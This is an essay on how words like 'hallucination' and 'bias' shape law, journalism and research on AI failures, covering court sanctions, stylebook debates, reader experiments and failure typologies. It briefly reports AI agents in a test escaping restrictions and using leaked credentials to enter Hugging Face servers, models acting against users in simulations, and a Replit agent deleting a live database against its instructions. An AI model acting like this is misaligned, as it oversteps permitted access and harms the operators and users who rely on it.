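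"Transparency" also refers to several duties to provide information, including instructions that let a business interpret a system's output, notices that tell people they are talking to a machine, and documents about general-purpose models. A company could meet all of these duties without anyone understanding why its language model gave a particular answer.

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. Most of the high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027, or until August 2028 for AI inside products that other safety laws already cover.

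The EU published its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models in July 2025. The safety chapter lists a tendency to "hallucinate", in quotation marks, among the model properties that could contribute to large-scale risks, along with discriminatory bias. Signatories with the most capable models have to consider this tendency when they look for risks. The list doesn't define "hallucinate", so one company could test for invented facts and another for unfaithful summaries. But the code sets no maximum rate, so the ambiguity could more easily distort a comparison between the companies than excuse either of them.

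### Two demands for unbiased AI in the United States

The Biden White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* described "algorithmic discrimination" as unjustified differences in treatment or impact that disfavour people because of traits such as race or sex. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI directed agencies to address it. A 2024 Colorado law used a similar definition, limited to unlawful differences, and required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people. Legislators later postponed the law's start to June 2026. In this tradition, bias is mainly something that happens to groups of people, whether or not anyone intended it.

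President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and called for AI free of "ideological bias". In July he signed "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which directs agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, calls for models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids developers to deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's output unless the user asked for them or can readily see them. Guidance issued by the White House budget office in December 2025 requires agencies to write the principles into their contracts and to obtain a way for users to report output that breaks the principles. Agencies must also obtain basic documents about a model from its vendor, but the vendor doesn't have to hand over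 the model's weights.

Colorado's definition includes unintended effects, while the order's neutrality principle concerns a developer's deliberate choice. The order also requires models to acknowledge uncertainty, so it covers failures that few people would call bias, such as stating a guessed birthday as fact. An agency could therefore pursue what researchers call hallucination under a heading about bias.

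Sometimes one system can satisfy both demands. NIST's 2024 guide gives the example of image generators that show too few women and members of racial minorities when asked for doctors or judges. Trump's order criticizes a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including Vikings and America's founders. A developer could vary the race and sex of unnamed doctors without changing those of historical figures. But an instruction to diversify every picture of people would fix the first problem and cause the second, and deleting it would bring the first back.

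In other cases the demands conflict. An employer might adjust the program that shortlists 50 men and 35 women so that it shortlists 40 women, to avoid a disparate impact. Someone who thinks the original scores were accurate would say that the adjustment introduced a bias. Trump made this kind of objection in a December 2025 order against state AI laws, saying that Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to produce false results. Supporters of the adjustment can reply that the scores may reflect past discrimination, in which case the adjustment would make them more accurate. Who is right depends on whether the scores predict good work equally well for men and women, and calling either version of the program biased does not settle that.

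### Cases that ChatGPT made up

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca after a metal serving cart struck his knee on a flight, and in 2023 Avianca asked a New York court to dismiss his claim. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, asked ChatGPT for cases supporting the argument that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing, and it supplied several that did not exist. Judge Castel's opinion in *Mata v. Avianca* describes one called "Varghese", which starts with Susan Varghese suing over a death and then discusses Anish Varghese, who was turned away by an airline from an overbooked flight.

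Judge P. Kevin Castel called the opinions "fake", "bogus" and "non-existent", and did not use the word "hallucination". The ruling rests on Rule 11 of the federal rules, under which anyone who signs a court filing certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments are supported by existing law, which a fake opinion is not, or by a serious argument for changing it. Because the court had raised the matter itself, Castel also had to find bad faith, not just carelessness.

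The evidence of bad faith all concerned the lawyers' conduct. Peter LoDuca, who signed the filing, had read none of the cases and later falsely told the court that he was on holiday. Schwartz had looked for "Varghese", failed to find it and kept quiet. Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to the judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions. Castel wrote that the record would have looked quite different if the lawyers had admitted the problem when Avianca first questioned the cases.

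A comparison, rather than a failure word, may have misled Schwartz. He testified that he had thought ChatGPT was "like a super search engine", and when he asked it whether "Varghese" was real, it answered yes. Castel did not believe all of his account. By the end, Schwartz described ChatGPT as a program that answered "without regard for the truth", which is nearly Frankfurt's definition of bullshit.

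By 2026 the word "hallucinations" had reached the appeals courts. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod of the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained it by quoting another judge, who used the term for a program generating facts that "just aren't true" (Elrod, 2026). Elrod listed 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements in a brief by the lawyer Heather Hersh. Hersh blamed publicly available versions of the cases. The court checked the summaries in the free databases Hersh named, found none of the quotations, and fined her $2,500.

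In 2024, the same court had considered a rule requiring lawyers to certify either that they had used no generative AI or that a person had checked its text. Thirteen people commented, many of them pointing out that lawyers already had to submit accurate information, and the court dropped the idea. Elrod accordingly wrote that the existing rules were enough and punished Hersh for failing to check the brief and then misleading the court about it.

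Replacing "hallucinated" with "wrong" throughout the opinion would not change the result. The result would also be the same if Hersh had copied the quotations from an inaccurate textbook. Other courts reason similarly. AEI's *A Ceaseless Struggle* quotes a Sixth Circuit ruling of April 2026 that lawyers' duties of competence and candour apply "no matter the tools attorneys use". In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the court held a former federal prosecutor, Rudy Renfer, responsible for fabricated quotations regardless of how they got into the brief.

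The duty is also more specific than the word "hallucinate" suggests. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors*, the Tenth Circuit expects lawyers to confirm that each case exists, that it supports the point and that the quotations are accurate. A lawyer who has heard only that chatbots "hallucinate cases" might just check that each case exists. That check would have exposed "Varghese" but missed nearly all of Hersh's quotations, which were attributed to real cases. Elrod notes that this kind of error is now common and harder to spot than a fake case.

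Nadia Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, sorts legal mistakes by what catches them. A free lookup tool catches a case that doesn't exist. A citator, a service that tracks later rulings, catches a case that another court has overturned. Only careful reading catches a real case that doesn't support the argument, and only a lawyer who knows the client would notice that a brief needlessly concedes a point. Few people would call that last mistake a hallucination, though the client could lose the case because of it.

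The word has probably been useful to judges in one respect, because a vivid term helped to spread the warning about AI errors in court. Elrod mentions the many news stories, training sessions and articles about these errors and concludes that lawyers can no longer plead ignorance of the risk.

### What a "hallucination case" is

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions that involve hallucinated material. It held about 712 decisions at the end of December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). Nadia Hicks reports that most involve people who represent themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

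The total can only go up, but Charlotin's quarterly counts fell from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by late November. Recent counts may rise as he finds more decisions, but he thinks the decline is real and credits better AI models and tools. He told Robert that there are not that many cases, "all things considered". In February, Elrod cited the same database as evidence that the problem was getting worse, which was a fair reading at the time.

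The entries in Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* are more varied than the title suggests. They include decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material and, as an exception, some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. In a 2023 Australian appeal, the court said only that a man without a lawyer had "perhaps" had help from a program such as ChatGPT. A Brazilian lawyer is listed for filing a fable, co-written with ChatGPT, in a type of case that did not allow such filings. The entry for *Mata* lists ten fabricated cases, seven misrepresented ones and a false quotation.

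*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) brought the barrister Matthew Lee's British tally to 100 in October. The tally counts suspected cases along with confirmed ones, so "hallucination" can be a guess about who or what invented a citation. A judge hardly needs to know, since a party may not rely on a fictitious case whoever made it up, but anyone using the totals to estimate how often chatbots invent cases does, because some entries may be human inventions and many chatbot errors never reach a judgment.

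### Do loose words derail the law?

In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (2026), the writer Amber Sinha argues that the usual terms for AI distort understanding, misdirect public concern and "derail legal and policy frameworks". Sinha's main example of a failure word is "hallucination". Like the philosophers who call ChatGPT's output bullshit, Sinha objects that the word suggests a temporary lapse in a system that normally perceives the truth, and so hides the fact that the technology is unreliable by design. Sinha makes a similar complaint about reporters who wrote of "sandbox breakouts" and "rogue" agents after AI agents in a test got past their restrictions and used leaked credentials to enter the servers of the company Hugging Face.

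The court rulings are evidence against the legal part of this argument. Judges in *Mata* and *Fletcher* reached the same kind of decision, though only the *Fletcher* opinion used the word "hallucination". In that opinion, Elrod attributes hallucination to the training and structure of AI programs, not to a passing lapse, and predicts that it has "no end in sight". The quarterly counts have fallen since then, so if the word misled Elrod at all, it was not in the direction Sinha fears.

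Sinha also recommends an approach that weakens the complaint. The legal scholar Daniel Solove treats privacy as a cluster of related protections with no single essence, and Sinha wants digital technology treated the same way. The EU's lawmakers did something similar with "bias", which they left undefined while setting separate duties for data, feedback and human oversight. A loose word may do little damage in a law that specifies who must do what, and Sinha cites no statute or ruling that went wrong because of a metaphor.

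But duties protect only the decisions they cover. NIST's definition of confabulation comes with no duty, so a hospital that relies on it has no more specific rule to correct a wrong guess about why a system failed. Definitions also come too late to influence which problems officials choose to regulate. Two administrations asked for AI without bias but wanted different things, and a voter who heard only the slogans could have thought they agreed. The officials do not seem to have been confused, because both administrations set out what they meant, and their disagreement was about discrimination and politics. The history of "bias" in US policy is good evidence that one word can cover opposed demands, but not that the word caused the opposition.

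The argument from legal duty is weakest for people without lawyers, who account for most of Charlotin's cases. Rule 11 binds them too, and courts have made some of them pay, but they may never have heard of it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study in which AI research tools made for lawyers, which look up real documents before answering, still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. A notice that a chatbot "may hallucinate" doesn't tell a tenant fighting an eviction to find each case in a free court database and read the passage it is supposed to contain. That instruction would work even for a tenant who had never heard the word "hallucinate".

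## News coverage and what readers infer from the words

A tenant who has never read a court ruling has probably seen a headline about a chatbot that "hallucinated" or an agent that "went rogue". Headlines have no room for definitions, so the third step of the distortion claim, that people reason badly from the words, should be easiest to confirm among people who follow the news. Researchers have studied this coverage, and several teams have run experiments on what people conclude from human-like descriptions of AI.

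### What studies of the coverage measure

The release of ChatGPT changed both the amount and the content of AI news. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, analysed more than 49,000 sentences from 5,846 articles mentioning AI, published on the most visited free English-language news sites in the twelve months centred on the release. In the second six months, media attention to AI rose tenfold from what was already a historic high. Experts and political leaders became more prominent, and AI became more closely associated with danger.

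Frame semantics sorts words by the kind of situation they call up and the roles in it. "Imagine", for example, calls up a situation in which somebody thinks, so a sentence in which a program "imagines" something puts the program in the thinker's role. Analysts can use this method to look for such sentences without first listing suspect words.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies reporting that human-like descriptions of AI are common in research, the media and public writing. Not all of this work is about newspapers. Matthew Shardlow and colleagues (2025) worked on automatically detecting human-like wording in language-processing conferences and journals, where the writers are researchers. Nanna Inie, Peter Zukerman and Emily Bender (2026) sorted human-like wording into categories, such as words for thinking,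 feeling and communicating. These categories show what to look for but not how common it is.

Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype*, analysed AI coverage in three leading US daily newspapers. The tone was mostly cautious, though a cautious article can still use the industry's words. The coverage gave more attention to everyday uses than to speculative futures, and articles were more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools.

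These findings cover topics, tone and human-like wording. They don't show how often reporters write "hallucination" where they could have written "error", or whether stories that use "hallucination" explain less about what went wrong.

### The request to ban "hallucinate"

The Associated Press (AP), a news agency, publishes a stylebook that many journalists use to settle questions of wording. AP has been inconsistent about "hallucinate". Its August 2023 guidelines on its own use of generative AI warned of the tools' tendency to "hallucinate" (Poynter, 2023). But when AP added ten AI terms to the stylebook, it told journalists to avoid language that gives AI systems human characteristics (Meir, *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*). The entry on generative AI referred to a tendency to generate inaccurate responses.

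In August 2026, someone on the social network Bluesky asked AP to ban "hallucinate" from news about AI, calling it "an inaccurate, industry-friendly term". The photography site PetaPixel thought this a fair point. According to its article *AP Stylebook Was Asked to Ban 'Hallucinate' When Referring to AI Mistakes* (2026), AP seemed unlikely to change its position soon but open to discussing it. The article gives no reasons for AP's position.

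The request referred to "AI fabrications", which is a mental metaphor too. Reporters would also lose some information under a ban. "The chatbot hallucinated a court case" means that the case does not exist, while "the chatbot made an error about a court case" could mean that it got the date wrong. "The chatbot cited a court case that does not exist" is as informative as the first version and only a few words longer.

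AP had already taken a different approach to another contested term, "AI agent". Roush (2026), in *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry*, reports that a new entry in the 2026 edition advises writers who use the term to explain what the technology does in the case at hand. A similar rule for "hallucinate" would let reporters keep the word if they also told readers what was false.

In September the stylebook's staff posted a reminder not to write about AI as if it were human, because it cannot think. Landymore's *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown* (2026) describes the angry reaction from AI enthusiasts. A month later Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’* (2026) advised journalists on how to avoid making machines seem more human than they are.

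### The argument about blame

The philosophers who call ChatGPT's output bullshit object mainly that "hallucination" is inaccurate. Other critics say the word protects companies. The writer Naomi Klein argued in The Guardian in 2023 that it supports the myth that AI companies are bringing a living intelligence into the world. Klein thought the executives who promised that AI would end poverty and solve climate change were the ones really hallucinating.

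Simon Fraser University's *‘Glosslighting’ the public* (2026) reports that researchers there object to a whole vocabulary of AI terms, whose use they call "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslighting". They think "hallucination" suggests that a human-like chatbot has made a simple mistake, when the false information is a systemic error for which a company should answer. They say "co-pilot" and "agentic AI" also divert attention from the people and companies making the decisions. They object to "bias" as well because, they argue, it presents problems as technical and so discourages people from asking whether to use a technology at all.

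Their list is less convincing as evidence about the industry's intentions. They label all of these "industry terms", but "data subjects" comes from data protection law, and Friedman and Nissenbaum used "bias" in 1996 to criticize computer systems that discriminate unfairly. John Tait also used "hallucination" as a criticism. Whatever its origin, a word can still protect companies through its effect on readers.

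In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, Bender and Inie (2026) propose replacements for anthropomorphic terms. The replacements are meant to describe systems by what people build and use them to do, and to present people, not machines, as acting.

| Usual wording | Proposed wording | A likely side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Undesirable output | Also covers insults and stereotypes |
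| The model shows bias | The model reflects bias | Points to the training data more than to the company |
| Goal | Success condition | Few, since engineers already think in these terms |
| ChatGPT assisted students | The students used ChatGPT | Makes the users responsible, not the company |
| AI agent | Probabilistic, unverified software manipulator | Readers may not recognise what it refers to |

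Bender and Inie admit that some of the replacements are clunky, but they think the added effort may be useful because it makes people consider what the technology does. But removing the human-like wording does not always put the blame where the critics want it. "The model reflects bias" resembles the explanation that LeCun's critics rejected in 2020 because it blamed only the data. If a chatbot gives a patient a dangerous dose, "the patient used a chatbot" presents the patient as the one who acted. Holding the company responsible requires naming it, as in "the company released a chatbot that gives wrong doses".

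"Undesirable output" also fares badly on the second step of the distortion claim, because it groups together more kinds of failure than "hallucination" does. Bender and Inie defend this breadth by saying that desirable and undesirable outputs differ only for the people who interpret them, not within the system. Research on semantic entropy is evidence against this, because some models' wrong answers vary more than their right ones.

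Critics also disagree about whether human-like words play down AI's problems or exaggerate them. Researchers at Simon Fraser University think "hallucination" makes a failure sound minor. Davis (2026), in *AI needs a new vocabulary*, warns that attributing intentions and emotions to machines can exaggerate the threat. Both could be right about different words, since "hallucinated" may sound forgivable and "went rogue" frightening. If so, an experiment that changes many human-like phrases at once could find no effect because the opposite effects cancel out.

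### Matched texts about language models and recommenders

The largest recent test is an experiment by Hou and colleagues, who recruited 900 people in the United States through the survey platform Prolific between January and May 2026. The sample was meant to exclude anyone with a background in computer science or AI. The researchers dropped people who got fewer than seven of nine reading questions right, which left 815 responses.

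Each person answered a survey before and after reading seven or eight pages. Four of the five groups read neutral explanatory articles about either language models or recommenders, the systems that suggest films and products. The researchers prepared two versions of each set. In the human-like version, they preferred verbs associated with people and made the AI the one that acts. In the plain version, they used more mechanical verbs or described the AI as a tool. The human-like version of one article about language models said that "nobody fully understands how they think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version said that "nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them". The fifth group read openly alarming articles about AI in their original wording.

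The surveys covered thirteen outcomes. For three of them, people read short stories about harm, such as a restaurant chatbot giving the wrong opening hours, and ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system by responsibility. One measured worry about humans losing control of AI. Seven were about AI replacing doctors, teachers, other experts and human company, including one score that combined the other six. The last two were confidence in safety testing and AI's overall effect on society.

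For each outcome, the researchers calculated:

> effect of wording = (change among readers of the human-like version) − (change among readers of the plain version)

Hou and colleagues assessed the results with Bayes factors. Failing to find an effect with an ordinary significance test is not in itself evidence that there is none. A Bayes factor compares how probable the results would be if wording had an effect with how probable they would be if it had none. A factor of 6 in favour of no effect means the results are six times as probable if wording has no effect. The researchers treated anything below 3 in either direction as inconclusive.

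When they pooled the two technologies, twelve of the thirteen outcomes favoured no effect. The exception, whether AI would match human teachers, was inconclusive. The results for language models alone were much less clear:

| Outcome | Language models | Recommenders | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility of the user | 2.64 | 1.55 | 6.67 |
| Responsibility of the developer or deployer | 4.91 | 3.63 | 6.36 |
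| Responsibility of the AI | 2.82 | 4.33 | 7.32 |
| Loss of human control | 1.94 | 4.88 | 7.14 |
| AI as good as human teachers | 0.63 | 3.76 | 1.78 |
| Effectiveness of safety testing | 3.08 | 6.09 | 7.96 |
| AI's effect on society | 6.64 | 5.32 | 8.21 |

The numbers are Bayes factors in favour of no effect. For language models, seven of the thirteen outcomes favoured no effect and six were inconclusive. The inconclusive outcomes were the user's responsibility, the AI's responsibility, loss of control, whether AI would match doctors, whether it would match teachers, and whether it could replace human company. The figure of 0.63 for teachers slightly favours an effect.

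Pooling makes the evidence look stronger partly because it doubles the number of readers and partly because some differences cancel. Among readers of the language-model articles, worry about losing control fell about 0.12 points less (on a five-point scale) after the human-like version than after the plain one. Among readers of the recommender articles, it fell about 0.06 points more after the human-like version, so the average difference is close to zero. Both differences are small enough to be chance, and a direct comparison of the two technologies was inconclusive. But for someone who thinks human-like wording matters mainly for chatbots, because they talk, the language-model results in the first column are more relevant than the pooled results in the last.

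The result for developers and deployers bears most directly on the blame argument, and for both technologies the evidence favoured no effect. Before reading anything, people on average ranked the user as most to blame, the developer or deployer second and the AI last. If these readers were excusing companies, they did so more often by blaming the user than by blaming the AI.

A ranking can miss a shift in blame, however. A reader who comes to blame a company slightly less, but still blames it more than the AI, gives the same ranks as before. People also read articles about language models in general and then judged separate stories about a restaurant's chatbot, whereas the critics worry about the wording in the report of the failure itself.

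The result also depends on the expected effect size. To calculate the factors, Hou and colleagues assumed that any real effects would typically be about an eighth of the width of the answer scale, or half a point on a five-point scale. When they halved that figure, only two of the thirteen language-model outcomes (preference for a human doctor and views of AI's effect on society) still had a factor of at least 3 in favour of no effect. The other eleven became inconclusive. Hou and colleagues describe their conclusions as generally consistent across these settings, and no outcome changed to favour an effect. But the experiment is much better evidence against moderate effects than against small ones.

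### What the alarming articles changed

The fifth group showed that a single reading session can change opinions. Its 97 members read excerpts from an overview of catastrophic AI risks, a news story about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's report on models acting against their users in simulations. Their rating of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40 points on a five-point scale, while the other four groups became slightly more positive. Their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32 points, while it rose in the other groups. The Bayes factors in favour of a change were about 147,000 and 37, respectively.

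This suggests that what an article reports matters more than whether it describes AI in human terms, which is how Hou and colleagues interpret it. But the alarming articles are a less complete check on the experiment than they seem, because they clearly changed only two of the thirteen outcomes. The results favoured no change in the responsibility assigned to users and to developers, and were inconclusive for loss of control. Nothing in the experiment clearly changed the answers about blame, so it is hard to tell whether wording has no effect on them or the questions are too insensitive to detect one.

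The answers on loss of control are also hard to compare because the researchers, to avoid repetition, used different statements before and after the reading, in the same order for everybody. The later statements were more extreme, for example that humans may no longer be able to turn off advanced AI. Agreement fell in all five groups, but least among readers of the alarming articles. Those articles may well have increased their readers' worry without the increase showing, because the later statements were harder to agree with.

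The researchers also asked people to describe a picture of a chatbot conversation before and after reading, and used a language model to count the human-like phrases in the descriptions. Readers of the human-like articles about language models did not increase their use of such phrases more than readers of the plain ones did, and the evidence for no difference was strong. Readers of the alarming articles did use more human-like phrases afterwards. Hou and colleagues also call this evidence strong, but the Bayes factor they report, 2.671, is below their own threshold of 3.

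### Blame for one particular accident

An experiment with students at the University of South Carolina came closer to what the critics describe, because the wording it tested was in the story of the failure. The paper, *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025), builds on earlier findings about accidents between people. In a 2011 experiment by Caitlin Fausey and Lera Boroditsky, participants who read that Mrs Smith "toppled the candle" blamed her more, and thought she should pay more, than participants who read that "the candle toppled". Another team has since replicated this result.

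In the newer experiment, 122 students read about "Dr. A.I.", a language model whose advice put several people in hospital and killed one. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended a dangerous home cure". In the other, the recommendation "was generated by" Dr. A.I., and the company was the subject of more active verbs. The students then rated from 1 to 100 how responsible the AI, the company and the patients were.

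| Average responsibility | AI as the one who acts | AI as a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Company | 72 | 69 |
| AI | 50 | 49 |
| Patients | 43 | 42 |

The average ratings hardly differ, and the company's is slightly higher in the version expected to reduce its blame. The researchers considered averages a poor guide because the ratings clustered at 0, 50 and 100, so they used a statistical model suited to ranked answers. In that model, the effect of the wording depended on students' experience with AI. Students with little experience held the AI more responsible when the wording presented it as the one that acted, but more experienced students did not. The model also showed less blame for the company in that version, especially among the more experienced students.

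This is the best support for the blame argument among these experiments, but it is weak. The effects appear in the statistical model but not in the averages, the p-values (0.032 for the AI and 0.036 for the company) are just below the usual cut-off, and the groups had 57 and 65 members. Experience had a much larger effect. The quarter of students with the least experience rated the AI's responsibility at 60 on average, and the quarter with the most rated it at 34.

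Besides the difference in grammar, only the first version contained the word "error". Readers learn from "made an error" that the program was supposed to do better, but they have to work that out when told that it "generated" a recommendation. This is the closest any of these experiments came to varying a failure word, and it was a side effect of varying the verbs.

### Trust in products

Human-like wording could also mislead by making people trust a system too much. In *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) tested 954 people, mostly from South Africa and the UK, to see whether such wording increases trust. They invented eight pairs of products, such as two online health services, and wrote two short advertisements for each product, one human-like and one plain. For each pair, participants saw one product in human-like wording and the other in plain wording,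 and chose which they would trust more. Which product got the human-like wording was random, so if wording had no effect, people should have chosen the human-like descriptions about half the time.

People chose the product with the human-like description in 2,544 of 4,985 choices, or 51%. The share was also 51% when they were asked which product would give its users better output. Neither figure differed significantly from half. People modestly favoured human-like descriptions of recommenders and personal assistants. Of two legal services, they preferred the human-like description of one and the plain description of the other. With so many products and age groups to compare, a few such differences would probably appear by chance.

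Bender was one of the researchers, and the paper lists many arguments against human-like descriptions, so they had reason to hope for a different result. Participants' comments also show a risk in plain wording. The plain version described an email assistant as running on "automatic pattern matching" instead of "artificial intelligence", and one participant trusted it with personal data "more than any AI". Another thought a legal service was probably more accurate because it did not use neural networks. Both had misunderstood what the products were. A newspaper that replaced "AI" with "probabilistic automation" throughout could mislead some readers in the same way.

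### Crediting a chatbot with a mind

The way a language model is presented can change what people think it is. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues, 2025), 470 Americans watched either one of three videos, each under five minutes long, or no video. One video explained how language models predict the next word, one described everyday uses, and one presented the models as companions. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, to what extent language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as intentions or memory.

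Those who saw the companion video gave an average of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. The difference was clear for thinking (5.00 against 4.47) and feeling (2.15 against 1.62), but absent for bodily capacities such as tiredness. It remained when the researchers left out five capacities that the video had mentioned. The effect is fairly large for a short video, but the feeling score was still near the bottom of the scale, and most viewers did not conclude that the chatbot had emotions.

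Viewers of the companion video reported less trust in a model's answers than viewers of the video about everyday uses (4.31 against 4.77). Critics expect human-like presentation to make people see a mind in the machine, and they expect seeing a mind to make people trust it too much, but the second effect did not appear here.

In a second experiment nine months later, with 604 new participants, Chen and colleagues also tested behaviour. People answered eight difficult factual questions with the help of a fictional system called Theta, which was sometimes wrong and sometimes contradicted itself. The companion video again raised ratings of mental capacities. Overall, the videos did not change how often people adopted Theta's answer, except that people who had seen the explanation of how language models work relied on Theta less when it contradicted itself. This is a reason for newspapers to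 explain how the models work, rather than only remove metaphors.

Using the system also weakened the effect of the companion video. Participants who rated the models' thinking before working with Theta gave 5.83, while those who rated it afterward gave 5.41. The videos differed in content as well as wording, so neither experiment isolates the effect of human-like language.

### How much people mind different failures

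Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) studied how people react when a chatbot apologises in *Who's Sorry Now*. They showed 162 people three conversations. In one, the chatbot cited a nonexistent article, which the researchers classed as a hallucination. In another, it suggested nursing or teaching to a girl who liked problem-solving, which they classed as bias. In the third, it got the time of a restaurant reservation wrong, a plain factual error.

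Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the mistake would make them angry and whether they would stop using the chatbot. The average was 3.69 for the hallucination, 3.43 for the factual error and 3.27 for the bias, and the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.083). However, participants were significantly more willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after the factual error than after the hallucination or the bias.

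These figures suggest that people distinguish between failures when they can see what happened. They do not show that "hallucination" sounds worse than "error", because the conversations described different events, such as an invented citation that could ruin a student's essay and a wrong reservation time that might only delay dinner.

Ashktorab and colleagues also asked participants how much chatbots control their own actions and are responsible for them. The average answer was 2.53 out of 7. In explaining their answers, about 39% of participants wrote that chatbots are only programmed code, and about 31% wrote that the people behind them are in control. Most of this sample already used chatbots and knew that they are programs. The students in the Dr. A.I. experiment, who had much less experience, gave the AI a substantial share of the blame. If human-like words mislead anyone about responsibility,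 it is most likely people who have rarely used AI.

### The comparison nobody in these experiments made

Together, these five experiments varied verbs, grammatical subjects, product descriptions, whole videos and the failures themselves, but none described the same failure to people using different words for it. They are therefore much more relevant to the general complaint about human-like language than to the specific claim that "hallucination" misleads people where "error" would not.

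An experiment that did this would be simple to design. Suppose a council's chatbot sends patients to a clinic that has closed, because the council never updated its website. One group reads that the chatbot "hallucinated" the address, another that it "made an error" and a third that it "repeated an old address from the council's website". All three groups then say who should fix the problem and which remedy would work. The correct answer is that the council should update its website, and a better model might not help, so the experiment could show whether a word makes people's reasoning worse. Comparing the first two groups would isolate the effect of the word "hallucinated", and the third would show how much it helps to state the cause briefly.

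With an ordinary comparison, such a study would need about 1,570 people per group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a small effect, a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation. Hou and colleagues had groups of 175 and 162 for language models, enough for the same chance of detecting a difference of about three-tenths of a standard deviation. Small effects could still matter in news. If one word led one reader in a hundred to blame the machine instead of its maker, it would have that effect on 10,000 of a story's million readers.

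None of the experiments followed people over time. The Hou experiment took readers 38 minutes on average, while a person who follows the news may see "hallucination" every week for years. The only hint about longer exposure comes from Chen and colleagues, who found that people credited language models with somewhat less capacity for thought in August 2025 than in November 2024 (5.22 against 5.58). If years of coverage describing chatbots in human terms had been persuading the public that they think, one would expect the rating to have risen. But the two samples were different people, recruited by slightly different rules, and many in the later sample may have used chatbots more by then.

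None of these experiments tested officials or editors. Hou and colleagues and Chen and colleagues deliberately recruited people without technical training, and the Dr. A.I. experiment used students. An official drafting a rule has more time and often a lawyer's advice, which could protect against a misleading word, but a mistake in the rule would affect everyone it covers. An editor might be misled before any reader is. For example, an editor who thinks of hallucination as an unpredictable lapse may not send a reporter to ask whether the company tested the chatbot on that kind of question. Researchers could test this by giving editors the same facts with a different failure word in each version and comparing the questions they want answered before publication.

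## Classifying errors by standard and mechanism

The fourth step of the distortion claim is that a finer typology of errors would help editors understand what could have gone wrong, so they can get reporters to ask something better than "did it hallucinate?" Researchers and companies have already published several typologies, which differ mainly in what they sort by.

### What existing typologies sort by

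*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) collects 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a product sold as AI caused harm because it didn't work. It sorts them by the source of the failure. Some products were meant to do something impossible, such as tell from a face whether someone is a criminal. Others had design or construction faults, or failed only after release, when conditions changed or someone set out to fool them. In the remaining cases, the seller had made false claims about what the product could do.

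Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) classifies failures by the kind of damage they do and by whether they occur only in agents or already occurred in older systems. A security failure makes data or a system unavailable, exposed or corrupted, while a safety failure harms users or society. Bias and hallucination are among the older failures, so a detailed list of agent failures can still fail to break the broadest terms into narrower ones.

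Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied systems in which several agents share a job, for example with one writing a program and another testing it. From 1,642 records of such work, they identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups: poor system design, poor coordination between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. They warn that one symptom can have different causes. If the finished program lacks a feature the customer wanted, one agent may have withheld the request, another may have ignored the message, or the system may have lost the early part of the conversation. These are three of the 14 kinds, and each needs a different fix.

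In *New sources of inaccuracy?*, Shao (2025) considers only false statements and divides the problem into supply and demand. The supply side covers questions that nobody can yet answer reliably, gaps and biases in the training data, the opacity of the model, and weak checking of its output. Opacity fits this list poorly, because it makes the causes of false statements hard to find but does not itself lead a model to write them. The demand side covers the individual, group and institutional reasons people believe the statements. Shao acknowledges that the two sides overlap, since a user's vague question can contribute to an error.

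Newer schemes cover agents already in use. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, sorted 695 reported incidents into 12 kinds, according to what the people involved could know, see, stop or undo. Instead of a single list of kinds, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, catalogued 487 events using separate fields, such as who or what acted, how the event came to light, and whether anyone suffered real harm.

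The deletion of a company's live database by a Replit coding agent shows how much the choice of criterion matters. Wang and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues both include it, and the definitions in the other schemes suggest where it would go:

| Scheme | Sorts by | The Replit deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Raji and colleagues | Where the trouble began | Missing safety feature |
| Microsoft | Kind of damage, and novelty | Security failure, because data became unavailable |
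| Cemri and colleagues | What went wrong in the agents' work | Disobeyed the task specification |
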